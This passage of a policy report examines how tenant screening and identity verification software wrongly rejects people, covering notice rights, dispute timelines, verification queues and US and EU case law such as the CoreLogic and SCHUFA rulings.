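| What respondents had seen | Private housing | Subsidised housing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice usually or always given | 18% | 52% |
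| Notice rarely or never given | 48% | 18% |
| Reasons usually or always given | 20% | 56% |
| Reasons rarely or never given | 39% | 13% |
| Copy of the report or score rarely or never given | 78% | 60% |

The figures count lawyers' answers, not denials, and lawyers may use the same word differently. One might answer "rarely" after seeing a notice in one case out of four, and another after seeing one in thirty. The respondents also mostly meet renters whose applications went badly. Someone who received a clear notice and fixed the error has less need of a lawyer, so the survey probably makes landlords look somewhat worse than they are. These problems are less likely to explain the difference between the two columns, because the same kinds of people answered for both. The difference suggests that landlords send more and better notices when a rule requires them to give reasons and an agency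 that funds them can check.

Even when private landlords give notice, they usually do it orally, according to 53% of respondents. A legal services lawyer in Louisiana said applicants typically hear that the problem was "their credit" or an eviction record, but aren't told about the free report. Other landlords never reply, or say the apartment is already taken. A renter who believes the apartment is taken has no reason to suspect a screening report. In the Connecticut lawsuit where building staff saw only a flag, the notice never arrived.

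Some of the missing notices may have been sent but never read. Screening companies' software often generates them automatically, and respondents noted that renters may ignore an email from a company they have never heard of, or may have moved from the address on the application. When the Louisiana lawyer's office asks a landlord for a denial letter, it usually receives one of these automatic notices. They tend to be vague ("Rental History Does Not Meet Property Requirements") and sometimes list several factors when only one excluded the applicant.

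Surveys of renters provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In a TechEquity survey of about 2,200 renters in California, Georgia and North Carolina, only 3% could name the company that had screened them. In California, 76% named their landlord or property manager instead. But the survey included applicants whose landlords accepted them and therefore owed them no notice. A direct test would ask only rejected applicants and check what their landlords had sent them.

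One older finding is more favourable. After the current duty took effect in September 1997, FTC staff reviewed apartment owners in several major cities and found "substantial compliance", although some owners were unsure of the details. The owners they reviewed were probably larger and better advised than the typical landlord, and most tenant scores were introduced after that review.

### Who can enforce the duty?

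A renter who receives no notice can do little about it. The FCRA normally lets consumers sue, but its notice provision rules out private suits over "any failure by any person to comply with this section". In *Perry v. First National Bank*, a 2006 case about a credit card offer, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit read "this section" to mean the whole notice provision, including the part that binds landlords. A few judges in Virginia disagreed, but very few other courts had followed them, according to a 2011 ruling quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson.

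Nassau Suffolk Law Services, a legal aid office in New York state, advises advocates to write to the landlord and point out the obligation, which may be enough to get the company's name. If that fails, enforcement is up to government agencies, and a landlord can defend itself by showing that it maintained reasonable procedures for complying.

Agencies have mainly pursued screening companies. In July 2026 the FTC accused one of them, RentGrow, of mishandling disputes and other failings, and the two sides proposed a $2.25 million settlement. The case did not concern landlords' failure to send notices, and there seems to be no prominent federal case against a landlord for that. Landlords have little incentive to send notices, since skipping them saves a little trouble and leaves the person most likely to complain uninformed.

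### Which errors can a notice expose?

Even if the landlord does everything the law requires and the renter orders the free report, what the renter can find out depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | What the renter can find out |
|---|---|
| Another person's record is on the report | The record, which they will recognise as not theirs |
| A record is sealed, too old or listed twice | The record, but they need to know the reporting rules to see the error |
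| The outcome of a case is missing | The case, and they may remember how it ended |
| An accurate record predicts little | The record, but not whether it mattered, and there is no inaccuracy to dispute |
| The landlord's income rule ignores a housing voucher | Nothing, because the rule is not in the report |
| The company makes more errors for their group | Nothing |

A denial notice helps most when the report contains a stranger's record, provided that the company hands over the file. One screening company paid a $100,000 penalty to settle FTC charges that it had rejected renters' requests for their files. Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company* (2026) describes a complaint that RentGrow failed to disclose a third-party database it used to add names and past addresses when matching court records to applicants. A renter in Anna's position would see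 Amy Miller's judgment on the report but not the mistaken address that linked the two women. If the address stays in the database, the same match could happen again.

A single notice cannot reveal an unequal error rate. Suppose a company attaches strangers' records to 5% of applicants in one group and 2% in another. If an applicant from each group asked 20 friends from their own group to order their reports, the applicant from the worse-affected group would have a 36% chance of finding no errors, and the other would have a 33% chance of finding at least one. Even thousands of notices would not be enough, because they leave out race and accepted applicants don't get them, so an advocate would not know how many people applied. The company has that total and would need only the applicants' race, or an estimate of it, to compare the rates.

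### After a failed identity check

It is unclear whether the FCRA applies to identity checks. A consumer report must come from a consumer reporting agency, bear on something such as a person's creditworthiness, character or personal characteristics, and help decide whether they are eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other things. A vendor that compares a selfie with a driving licence can argue that it reports only whether two photographs match. That argument is weaker if a bank refuses an account because the applicant's address doesn't match a credit bureau's file. The right to a notice may therefore depend on which step failed, which the applicant may not know without a notice.

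Benefits law fills only part of the gap. An American who is formally refused unemployment benefits has a right to a hearing, so the state has to tell them about the refusal. Someone stuck at the selfie check may never get a formal refusal, because the agency considers their application unfinished.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) require a notice after a successful check, but they don't appear to require an identity service to tell rejected applicants which step failed or why. Their usability advice favours clear instructions about other ways to prove one's identity. Those instructions are more useful than a reason to someone who needs a benefit this week, but they don't help that person judge whether the software was at fault.

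Security concerns explain some of this silence. If a service told a fraudster that the barcode on a fake licence did not match the printed name, the fraudster could fix the mismatch in the next fake. The same caution makes little sense when the software can't extract the face from the card, which was the most common failure in Homeland Security's first round of selfie-matching tests. Asking the applicant to photograph the card again in better light would give an impostor almost no useful information.

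There seems to be no survey of what rejected applicants see that is comparable to the National Consumer Law Center's survey on renters. Pa Edrissa Manjang's case shows that even a specific reason may be wrong. He learned through litigation which logins Uber said had triggered his suspension, and very few people locked out of an account ever sue. No message from Uber could have shown him whether its software failed Black couriers more often.

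### The European right to an explanation

European law bases the right to an explanation on the decision rather than the report. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a business makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws heavily on it. By that reasoning, a tenant screening company would probably have to provide this information if the landlord nearly always follows its score, even though the landlord makes the final decision.

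In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court specified what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy enough. The court held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's data. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use them. The court suggested that a company might instead explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

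An answer of that kind would help Anna a great deal, because she could learn from it which corrections would change the result. An American landlord could comply fully with the FCRA without telling her this.

Companies usually object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court lets them raise this objection, but they then have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. That could take a long time, and CK's dispute had already lasted years. People also generally have to ask for the explanation. A landlord who actually weighs the applications can argue that the decision was not automated.

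The right is also less useful for face checks than for records. An applicant who learns that their selfie scored 63 against a threshold of 70 can't correct anything except perhaps the lighting. An applicant could ask a scoring company whether a different postcode would have changed the result, which might reveal a suspicious factor, but the answer would not include error rates for other people. The EU's AI Act provides for a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, but its list of those systems excludes face verification used only to confirm a person's claimed identity.

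## Can a wrongly rejected person get the decision corrected in time?

A renter can have a false record removed from a screening report, but rarely before the landlord has rented the home to someone else. People who fail an identity check have more ways to try again, and the quickest take minutes. But in April 2021, unemployed Americans in many states waited more than four hours on average for a video call to verify their identity.

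### A dispute by the calendar

The FCRA gives a screening company 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 if the renter sends more evidence during the investigation. That period begins when the company receives the dispute, and before that the renter has to get the notice and the file. Anna Miller's dispute might go like this if her landlord sends a proper notice and she responds quickly.

| Day | Anna's dispute | The apartment |
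|---|---|---|
| 0 | The landlord rejects her and names the screening company | Vacant |
| 1 | She asks the company for her file | The landlord offers it to the next applicant |
| 5 | She is waiting for the file | The next applicant signs a lease |
| 8 | The file arrives | Let |
| 12 | The company receives her dispute, with copies of court papers | Let |
| 42 | The company's 30 days run out | Let |
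| 57 | The company's 45 days run out, if she sent more evidence | Let |

The apartment's dates are invented, but the outcome doesn't depend much on them. If the company sent the file the next day, Anna disputed it the day after, and the investigation took only a week, she would get the result around day 10. She would still lose the apartment unless the landlord had no other suitable applicant.

A successful dispute doesn't reopen the application either. Anna can ask the company to tell anyone who received her report in the past six months that it has deleted an item, so the landlord may learn of the mistake. But the FCRA doesn't require the landlord to reconsider, and by then another tenant has a lease, so the correction can only help with her next application.

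She also needs somewhere to live in the meantime. If she applies for one apartment a week during the 30-day investigation, at $35 per application, she will spend about $140, and the same errors may lead to rejection each time.

### Does a dispute fix the record?

The company must delete any item that it finds inaccurate or can't verify. This rule should help Anna with Amy Miller's judgment, because the court file has no date of birth to link the judgment to Anna. Anna's withdrawn case from 2024 may be harder to fix, because the outcome is in a separate court document. A company that only rechecks its broker's database will find the same filing without the outcome.

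Credit bureaus may check disputed information only superficially. The Real Deal's *The Problem With Tenant Screening Reports* (2022) reports that bureau employees each handle around 90 disputes a day and usually accept the answer of whoever supplied the information. In an eight-hour day, that leaves just over five minutes per dispute. The magazine adds that tenant screening companies are less studied and that disputing their errors is even more complicated.

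There are no public figures for how many tenant screening disputes end in a correction. The closest substitute is the CFPB's count of 4,500 complaints about obstacles to getting errors fixed, just under a fifth of the tenant screening complaints it analysed in 2022. Money magazine described these as complaints that companies failed to correct reports within 30 days, but the CFPB's description covers any obstacle. The count doesn't give a rate, because neither source gives the number of renters who filed disputes.

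When wrong information returned on some renters' later reports, it may have come from another company, since a dispute corrects one company's file but not the broker's database. Suppose Anna's local landlords use five screening companies, four of which buy records from the same broker. After she corrects the report from one of those four companies, the other three may still match her to Amy Miller. The FCRA requires a company to tell someone when it puts a deleted item back in their file, but this doesn't cover a different company making the same mistake for the first time.

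Anna could ask the other companies for her file in advance. But a company that assembles reports only when a landlord orders one may have nothing to show her, so she might not find the error until another landlord rejects her. It would be more efficient for the company that deletes a record to tell the broker, and for the broker to tell everyone who bought the record.

### A refused appeal

Some renters have no false record to dispute. Bedayn (2024), in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*, reports that Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in spring 2021 and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. She had already given notice to her previous landlord and was looking after her granddaughter.

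Louis sent the management company references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening result.

An FCRA dispute probably wouldn't have helped her. She complained that the score gave too much weight to her credit history, whether or not the history was accurate, and ignored better evidence. Sixteen years is about 190 monthly payments, which are far better evidence of whether someone pays rent than an old debt is. Landlords have reason to be careful about references, which can be forged, but the management company could have phoned the two landlords that afternoon.

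Louis's son eventually found her an apartment on Facebook Marketplace that cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area. She later led a class action against SafeRent, which produced the score. The case settled in 2024, too late for her to get the apartment she had lost in 2021.

### Ways back after a failed identity check

A late correction still helps someone wrongly denied unemployment benefits because, unlike a rental home, the benefits cannot go to another applicant. But an applicant whose money arrives six weeks late may already have missed a rent payment.

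Most services offer only some of the following routes.

| Way back | Problems it can solve | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again | Glare, blur, poor light | An old licence photograph, or details that don't match official records |
| Using another document | A damaged card, or a type of card that the software reads badly | People who have only one document |
| Video call with a trained reviewer | A failed face match, a recent change of name | People without a camera or good internet, and long queues |
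| In-person check | No smartphone, or a card that won't photograph well | People who can't travel, and some mismatched records |
| Written complaint | A wrong fraud flag, or a service that keeps failing | Anyone who needs an answer this week |

The main volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets complaint rules for both the identity service and the agency using it. Both must explain their complaint process on a public website and let people track their complaints. Staff must review the evidence impartially, and a person must be able to override an algorithm's decision about a complaint. Both organizations must resolve problems "expeditiously", but the guidelines don't set a number of days, whereas tenant screening companies have a deadline.

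NIST also recommends, but does not require, that organisations record how many people seek redress and how long it takes on average. An agency could therefore comply without knowing how long it takes to resolve complaints. NIST further recommends counting failures at each step of the check and comparing results by age, sex or postcode, which would show whether some groups fail more often.

The volume on identity proofing by Temoshok and colleagues requires an identity service to set out which failures a trained referee can handle. If the referee turns someone down, the service must record the reason, though the guidelines don't appear to give the applicant a right to see it. If the service offers referees to people who fail a fraud check, it must give the referee a summary of what went wrong. Without one, a referee who knew only that the software had flagged a phone number as suspicious would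 have to guess why.

The guidelines also recommend letting someone vouch for an applicant who lacks documents. The identity service first has to verify the person vouching at least as strictly as it would verify the applicant. For example, a caseworker could vouch for a homeless client, but a friend who had also failed the check could not.

### Does a second attempt fix a false rejection?

Grother and colleagues remark that users can usually fix a false non-match with a second attempt. Rejection rates for complete identity products allow a rough test of this.

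Marmot, the best product in GSA's study, rejected 10.5% of genuine people. How much a second attempt would help depends on why it rejected them. If attempts were independent, the chance of failing twice would be 0.105 × 0.105, or 1.1%. But suppose half of those rejected, 5.25% of all applicants, have a problem that will make every attempt fail, such as an old licence photograph. The other applicants would then each have about a 5.5% chance of failing on any attempt.

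| Attempts allowed | Still rejected if failures are independent | Still rejected if half of those rejected would always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |

In the last column, tries after the second barely help, because almost everyone still being rejected has a problem that trying again can't fix. Some real failures are clearly of this kind. In Homeland Security's tests, one document checker rejected more than 97% of genuine Maryland and California cards. Even if its failures were independent from one attempt to the next, about 94% of people with those cards would fail two attempts in a row.

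Retries can also widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of a random failure on each attempt, but 1% of group A and 4% of group B have a problem that makes them fail every time. On the first attempt, the software rejects 6.0% of group A and 8.8% of group B, so group B's rate is about 1.5 times as high. Allowing three attempts lowers the rates to 1.0% and 4.0%, but group B's rate is then four times as high. An audit of first attempts alone would understate this relative gap.

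GSA's study could show how common lasting problems are, because each volunteer used all five products. If most people who failed one product passed the other four, changing the lighting or the software would probably be enough. If the same people failed nearly all of them, they would need a different kind of check. The preliminary rejection rates alone can't show which of these happened.

Operators also have a reason to limit retries. An impostor who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a stolen licence has nearly a 2 in 10,000 chance over two independent attempts. That is still small, but an impostor who resembles the victim starts with a much higher chance. Offering people another way to verify their identity after two or three failures is therefore better for both honest applicants and security.

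### Hours in a video queue

ID.me, a private company that verifies identities for government agencies, sent applicants to a video call when its automated check failed. During the pandemic it worked for at least 25 state agencies, most of which were paying unemployment benefits. According to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), a release from two US House committees, 10% to 15% of users could not verify themselves automatically and had to make a video call. Some of those people were impostors, so this figure isn't a false rejection rate. ID.me says agencies often hired it to pick out genuine people from groups the agencies already considered suspicious.

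The table shows the average wait in minutes for a video reviewer, from ID.me's own records.

| State programme | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 575 | 3 | 89 | 24 |
| California | 281 | 3 | 120 | 29 |
| Texas | 253 | 3 | 99 | 25 |
| New Jersey | 6 | 3 | 95 | 26 |
| Mississippi | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In April 2021 the average wait for human review was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states with figures. By July it was about three minutes almost everywhere, so human review doesn't have to be slow. But the long waits returned the following winter. An applicant's chance of a prompt correction therefore depended heavily on the month they lost their job.

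These averages probably understate the problem. ID.me started counting when a user had uploaded all the necessary documents and stopped when a reviewer answered. The figures therefore leave out the time users spent finding the documents and getting the upload to work, and presumably also leave out people who gave up before reaching a reviewer.

Long waits are also harder for people without their own devices. The committees pointed out that about 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021 and 23% had no computer, and that many of them relied on shared machines, such as those in public libraries. It's hard to use a library computer for four hours straight. Appointments would have helped, but ID.me had removed them because it decided they were "hindering efficiency". Removing them may have saved reviewers the time lost to missed appointments, but it meant applicants had to wait.

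The committees said that no other state came close to New Jersey's average wait of six minutes in April 2021, and they credited a contract with another company that let applicants verify themselves in person. But in ID.me's records, Mississippi's average that month was one minute, and by January 2022 New Jersey's wait was 95 minutes, about as long as in Texas. In-person checks may well have shortened New Jersey's wait somewhat, but the figures don't show that they explain the difference between states. Mississippi's waits stayed at four minutes or less that winter while most other states' grew, which suggests that its callers had a separate queue or priority.

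ID.me (2022) told the committees that it had since begun letting Californians who claim benefits go straight to a video reviewer. Applicants who expect the software to reject them no longer have to fail the automated check first, but their wait still depends on the length of the queue.

### A trip to the post office

Login.gov offers an in-person check instead. The user enters their details online, receives a barcode, and takes it to a post office with their identity card. The clerk compares the name and address on the card with what the user entered, and the photograph with the person at the counter. Login.gov then emails the result within 24 hours, according to its help page, *Verify your identity in person*. The clerk never learns the result, so can't explain a failure. The help page advises users who fail to try again or contact the agency whose service they wanted.

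In-person identity checks are widely available at post offices. The US Postal Service started with seven post offices around Washington in February 2022 and expanded the pilot to more than 18,000, according to USPS's *Identity check*. *USPS IPP-B Spot Checks*, in Login.gov's staff handbook, reports that 99% of the public is within 10 miles of a participating post office. It also describes monthly checks in which Login.gov employees visit post offices as customers to see how the process works. USPS says the whole process takes about 90 seconds for a similar service for people claiming unemployment benefits, but that seems to cover only the time at the counter, not the journey or the queue.

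Login.gov still checks the user's details against outside records before it issues the barcode. A visit to the post office helps someone whose card won't photograph properly or who has no camera. It probably doesn't help someone who has just moved, or whose Social Security number is attached to the wrong name in a commercial database, because that person may never get a barcode.

Figures on how many people complete the process are scarce. In early 2024, GSA ran a pilot that let users choose the post office at the start. Previously, they could go there only after failing to upload a card. The pilot ended once 1,000 users had reached the in-person stage. Of those who were verified, 57% had chosen the post office from the start, according to GAO. That is good evidence that many people want the option, which GSA made permanent that April. It doesn't show how many people gave up before reaching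 the counter, or how many of the 57% would have passed online.

In October 2024, Login.gov added a remote selfie match, which may have led more people to need to go to the post office. In June 2025, GSA published a plan to address agencies' technical complaints about Login.gov. GAO still considers its recommendation on those complaints only partly addressed, because GSA has not shown that it fixed the specific problems agencies reported, including failed attempts to create accounts.

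### Acting before the denial

Identity services can, from the start, offer people a second way to prove their identity. Landlords could also prevent many wrongful rejections instead of correcting them afterwards, and there are four proposals for doing this.

One remedy is for landlords to show applicants the report before deciding. The FCRA already requires employers to do this before rejecting someone because of a background check, but it doesn't require it of landlords, as The Real Deal notes. Anna would immediately recognise that Amy Miller's judgment was not hers. However, the rule for employers doesn't set a number of days they must wait, and an hour to respond would give Anna little protection.

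A reusable report goes further, because the renter reads it and can correct mistakes before she applies anywhere. She pays for it once and shows it to several landlords. Colorado passed a law in 2023 that requires most landlords to accept such reports if they are no more than 30 days old. The age limit protects landlords from outdated information, but a renter who disputes an error on the day the report arrives may not get the correction until the report has expired, and she will then need to buy another. Starting about two months before she plans to move would allow time for this, but that doesn't help someone who has just received notice to leave.

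If courts sealed eviction cases when landlords file them, most cases that tenants win or settle would never reach brokers' databases. California does something close to this by keeping cases from public view unless the landlord wins within 60 days. The renter doesn't have to read a report, spot an error or meet a deadline. Landlords lose some information, since a tenant who settled a case may have been behind on the rent.

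Upturn wants screening companies to stop reporting court records entirely because it says matching them to people is "unavoidably inaccurate". That description seems too strong where the court file has a full date of birth, but it is fair where the file contains only a name.

Sealing and showing the report work better together than either does alone. Anna's report gives her a score of 5, and her landlord requires 70.

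| Remedy | Errors removed | Anna's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 |
| Sealing cases at filing | Three entries for her two dismissed or withdrawn cases | 50 |
| Seeing the report first | The stranger's judgment and the mislabelled dog fine | 55 |
| Both | All five | 100 |

The third row assumes that Anna has time to correct only the two most obviously wrong entries. With more time and the court papers, she might correct all the wrong entries.

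The last proposal is to hold the home while the renter disputes the report. It is the only one of the four that directly addresses the timing problem, and it is the most expensive for landlords. An apartment that rents for $1,800 a month loses about $60 each day it is empty, so holding it for a full 30-day investigation would cost $1,800. Some applicants would also file hopeless disputes to keep their place in the queue.

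A short hold with a fast check would be far cheaper. A three-day hold would cost the landlord $180, and at RealPage's price of $7 a record, the company could verify all five of Anna's entries by hand for $35. If the company had to pay for the empty days whenever its report was wrong, it would have a reason to check records before selling them. But three days may be too short if the court has to find a paper file.

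Large landlords could instead offer the renter their next suitable vacancy. A company with 300 apartments, a third of which get new tenants each year, has a vacancy about every four days. An owner of four apartments might not have another for months.

There is little direct evidence that any of these four remedies gets more renters into homes. The best support for sealing is indirect, since landlords in So's experiment counted dismissed cases against applicants even when the report showed the dismissal. None of the four would have been enough for a voucher holder such as Louis, because the score left out the evidence in her favour. She needed someone at the management company with the authority to read her two references and change the decision.

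## Who is legally answerable for a wrong or unequal denial?

A landlord may blame the screening company for a denial while the company says landlords make their own decisions, leaving the applicant to work out which of them, if either, broke the law. In the United States, a renter can generally hold the screening company responsible for a wrong record, and the landlord responsible for a rule that excludes one group more than another without good reason. In February 2026, a federal appeals court rejected an attempt to hold a screening company responsible for an unequal rule as well. The EU's highest court, by contrast, can treat a score as the decision itself. People wrongly rejected by face verification software have fewer options under either system.

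### A shoplifting charge and a bigger apartment

Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail suffered a traumatic brain injury in an accident in 2015. In April 2016, she asked to move from her one-bedroom apartment in Windham, Connecticut, to a two-bedroom so that he could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran a background check on Mikhail and turned him down. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont, describes these events in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026).

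WinnResidential used CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal record product. Landlords choose which kinds of offence count, whether to include charges without a conviction, and how far back to look (up to seven years for charges and 99 for convictions). The software searches a database of records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reports those that match. Users can see the full records by default, but WinnResidential had turned this off because its executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the decisions of staff at the building. The staff saw only whether a record existed.

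Mikhail's result was "Record(s) Found", with a message asking the landlord to check that the records applied to the applicant, but the staff had no records to check. WinnResidential sent a denial notice, but it never reached the family, and Arroyo heard about the decision from the site manager.

Arroyo learned the reason in December 2016, when WinnResidential told her that CrimSAFE had found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She contacted the court there, and by April 2017 the charge no longer stood. She had also filed a complaint with the state's human rights commission, with help from the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group. The commission held a hearing on 13 June 2017. Ten days later WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, about 14 months after rejecting him.

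In its answer to the complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Arroyo settled with WinnResidential, and in April 2018 she and the centre sued CoreLogic. They mainly claimed that screening by criminal record violates the FHA because it has a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. They couldn't claim that the report was wrong, because the charge was still pending when CrimSAFE found it.

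### Why the court cleared CoreLogic

After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, because landlords decide whom to accept. The US government told the appeals court that the ruling was wrong and that a screening company can be liable, according to Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*.

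The Second Circuit agreed with the government on that point. The FHA makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, for a prohibited reason. The court held that these words don't exclude any type of defendant, and noted that courts have considered FHA claims against banks, insurers, local governments and estate agents. It also thought Congress expected the act to cover denials based on criminal records. In 1988 Congress added an exception for people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, which would have been pointless if the act didn't cover such denials.

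But Arroyo also had to prove that CoreLogic caused the denial. CoreLogic clearly contributed, since WinnResidential rejected Mikhail because of its report, but courts also require proximate cause, a direct connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In a 2017 case about Bank of America, the Supreme Court said that foreseeable harm isn't enough to establish proximate cause under the FHA, and that liability doesn't usually go beyond the first step in the chain of events.

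In the Arroyos' case, the court found that WinnResidential chose which records counted, which employees could see them, and what to do about a match. It concluded that CoreLogic, which supplied the product, was too indirectly connected to the denial, so the claim failed before the court had to decide whether the screening policy was justified.

Arroyo argued that it should be enough for liability that CrimSAFE made housing harder to obtain. The court replied that housing is so connected to the rest of the economy that this test would cover almost anybody. The concern is reasonable, because a court that puts its files online also makes housing harder to get for people with records. But a company that sells background checks to landlords is much more directly involved in their decisions than a court clerk, and judges could probably distinguish the two.

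She also argued that CoreLogic could have designed the product differently, for example by leaving out old records and charges without convictions. The court replied that federal law lets CoreLogic report charges less than seven years old, and that holding it liable for what landlords did with lawful information would again go beyond the first step. The court's point about causation is stronger than its point about lawful reporting, because a landlord can also lawfully read an old criminal record but may still violate the FHA by rejecting everyone who has one.

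Another argument was that CoreLogic gave building staff a bare result and withheld the records they needed to judge it. The court pointed out that WinnResidential had switched off the staff's access. That is a good reason to think WinnResidential was responsible in this case, but CoreLogic had built a product that let a landlord hide the records from the employees who received the message to check them.

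The last argument, known as the "cat's paw" theory, comes from employment law. An employer can be liable when an unbiased manager fires a worker after believing a biased supervisor's false complaints. Arroyo argued that WinnResidential had similarly passed on CoreLogic's result. The court held that the theory applies only when the person deciding doesn't exercise independent judgment. WinnResidential had applied its own policy to accurate information, as CoreLogic had instructed.

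### Did anyone decide about Mikhail?

The court was surely right that WinnResidential wrote the policy, but it is less clear that anyone exercised judgment about Mikhail before the company rejected him. WinnResidential made its choices when it configured the software, and the employee who told Arroyo the result couldn't see that the record was a single unresolved shoplifting charge.

WinnResidential's statement that it trusted CoreLogic is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because a company answering a discrimination complaint has a reason to distance itself from the decision. The company may also have meant that it trusted CoreLogic to report records accurately, not to decide which records matter.

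Suppose two landlords each receive 100 reports showing a criminal record. One reads every file and accepts 40 applicants, and the other rejects all 100 without opening a file. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, the vendor would probably escape liability in both cases, because both landlords set their own criteria and could have accepted anyone. The second landlord is plausible, since 37% of California landlords in the survey by TechEquity and So said they followed scores and recommendations.

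The court's reasoning in the CoreLogic case may not protect a company that sells a predictive score. The court stressed that the disputed policies did not originate with CoreLogic. That would be harder to say of a score if the company chose the factors and weights and the landlord has never seen them. The company could still argue that the landlord picks the minimum score and makes the final decision. SafeRent settled its case over such a score, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

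For a filter like CrimSAFE, renters in the three states must now bring a disparate impact claim against the landlord. That makes the evidence harder to collect, because a single landlord may have too few applicants to compare groups reliably. Plaintiffs may be able to use arrest or conviction rates for the local population instead, because HUD's regulation covers a practice that "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect. A landlord can reply that its applicants differ from the general population.

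### Can an advocacy group sue?

The Second Circuit dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim because the centre had no standing, meaning no injury of its own that entitled it to sue in federal court. In *Havens* (1982), the Supreme Court let a housing group sue an owner of apartment complexes because the owner's false information had interfered with the group's counselling and referral services. Lower courts came to read *Havens* as covering any group that had to spend money countering a defendant's conduct.

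The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2024, when medical associations challenged the rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. It held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. The Connecticut centre had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping people it suspected CoreLogic had harmed, and revising its training. The appeals court found this no different from what the medical associations had done. Five months after oral argument, the centre asked to withdraw its claim, but the appeals court refused, noting that such a late withdrawal would not save anyone time.

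The ruling mattered most for Black applicants. The Arroyos are not African American, so only the centre could bring the claim about Black applicants, and the court never considered the merits of that claim. Whitford (2026) wrote in *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal* that consumer groups are finding it increasingly hard to win in federal court.

Advocacy groups are often better placed than renters to notice unequal denials, since a renter normally sees only their own. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), whose members are mostly such groups, says these groups process the vast majority of US housing discrimination complaints. In NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*, they and the Justice Department account for 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. Funding cuts forced most of the groups to reduce their services and some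 to close temporarily, so the fall doesn't show that discrimination declined. The national total is unknown because HUD refused to give NFHA its figures. More than 55% of the counted complaints concerned disability, and the count doesn't show how many involved screening software.

Advocacy groups may still have standing if a defendant directly disrupts their counselling work. They can also help a renter sue in the renter's own name, as the Connecticut centre did, but they need to find a suitable renter who knows that a screening report was involved and is willing to spend years in court. The Arroyos' case ended almost ten years after WinnResidential rejected Mikhail.

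### The file Mikhail's mother could not get

Arroyo might have resolved the shoplifting charge much sooner if she had seen the report. She asked CoreLogic for it in June 2016 as her son's conservator, the person a court appoints to act for someone who can't manage their own affairs. Her copy of the court certificate didn't show the raised seal required for the certificate to be valid.

CoreLogic sent a letter about the problem, but the post office returned it. In September CoreLogic told Arroyo that it needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, which he lacked the legal capacity to give. In November, after she passed along a lawyer's advice, CoreLogic agreed to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She sent another copy without a visible seal and did not respond to three calls about it.

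The trial judge held that CoreLogic broke the FCRA by asking for an impossible document, and awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages of three times that amount. The Second Circuit reversed. It accepted that Mikhail had enough of an injury to sue, because getting the file earlier could have led to an earlier dismissal of the charge. But Arroyo never sent a valid copy, even after CoreLogic told her what it needed, so she could not show that its earlier demand had kept the file from her.

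A screening company has to check who is asking, because otherwise anyone could obtain a stranger's criminal and credit history. But the ruling makes it hard to win damages for bad instructions. An applicant has to show that they would have sent the right document if asked, and many people give up after an impossible request.

The Arroyos also lost a claim that the document rules had a disparate impact on disabled people. CoreLogic had never before received a request from a conservator, so they could not show a pattern. Most claims about rare circumstances will also lack the numbers to show one, however badly a policy handles those circumstances.

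### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) faced a similar argument about responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

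SCHUFA calculated the score, and a lender refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was particularly concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not, because it generally doesn't know how the score works. Similarly, WinnResidential told the Connecticut commission that it did not know the facts behind its denials.

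Under the ruling, a scoring company whose score counts as a decision may produce it only where a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises scoring must provide the same protection.

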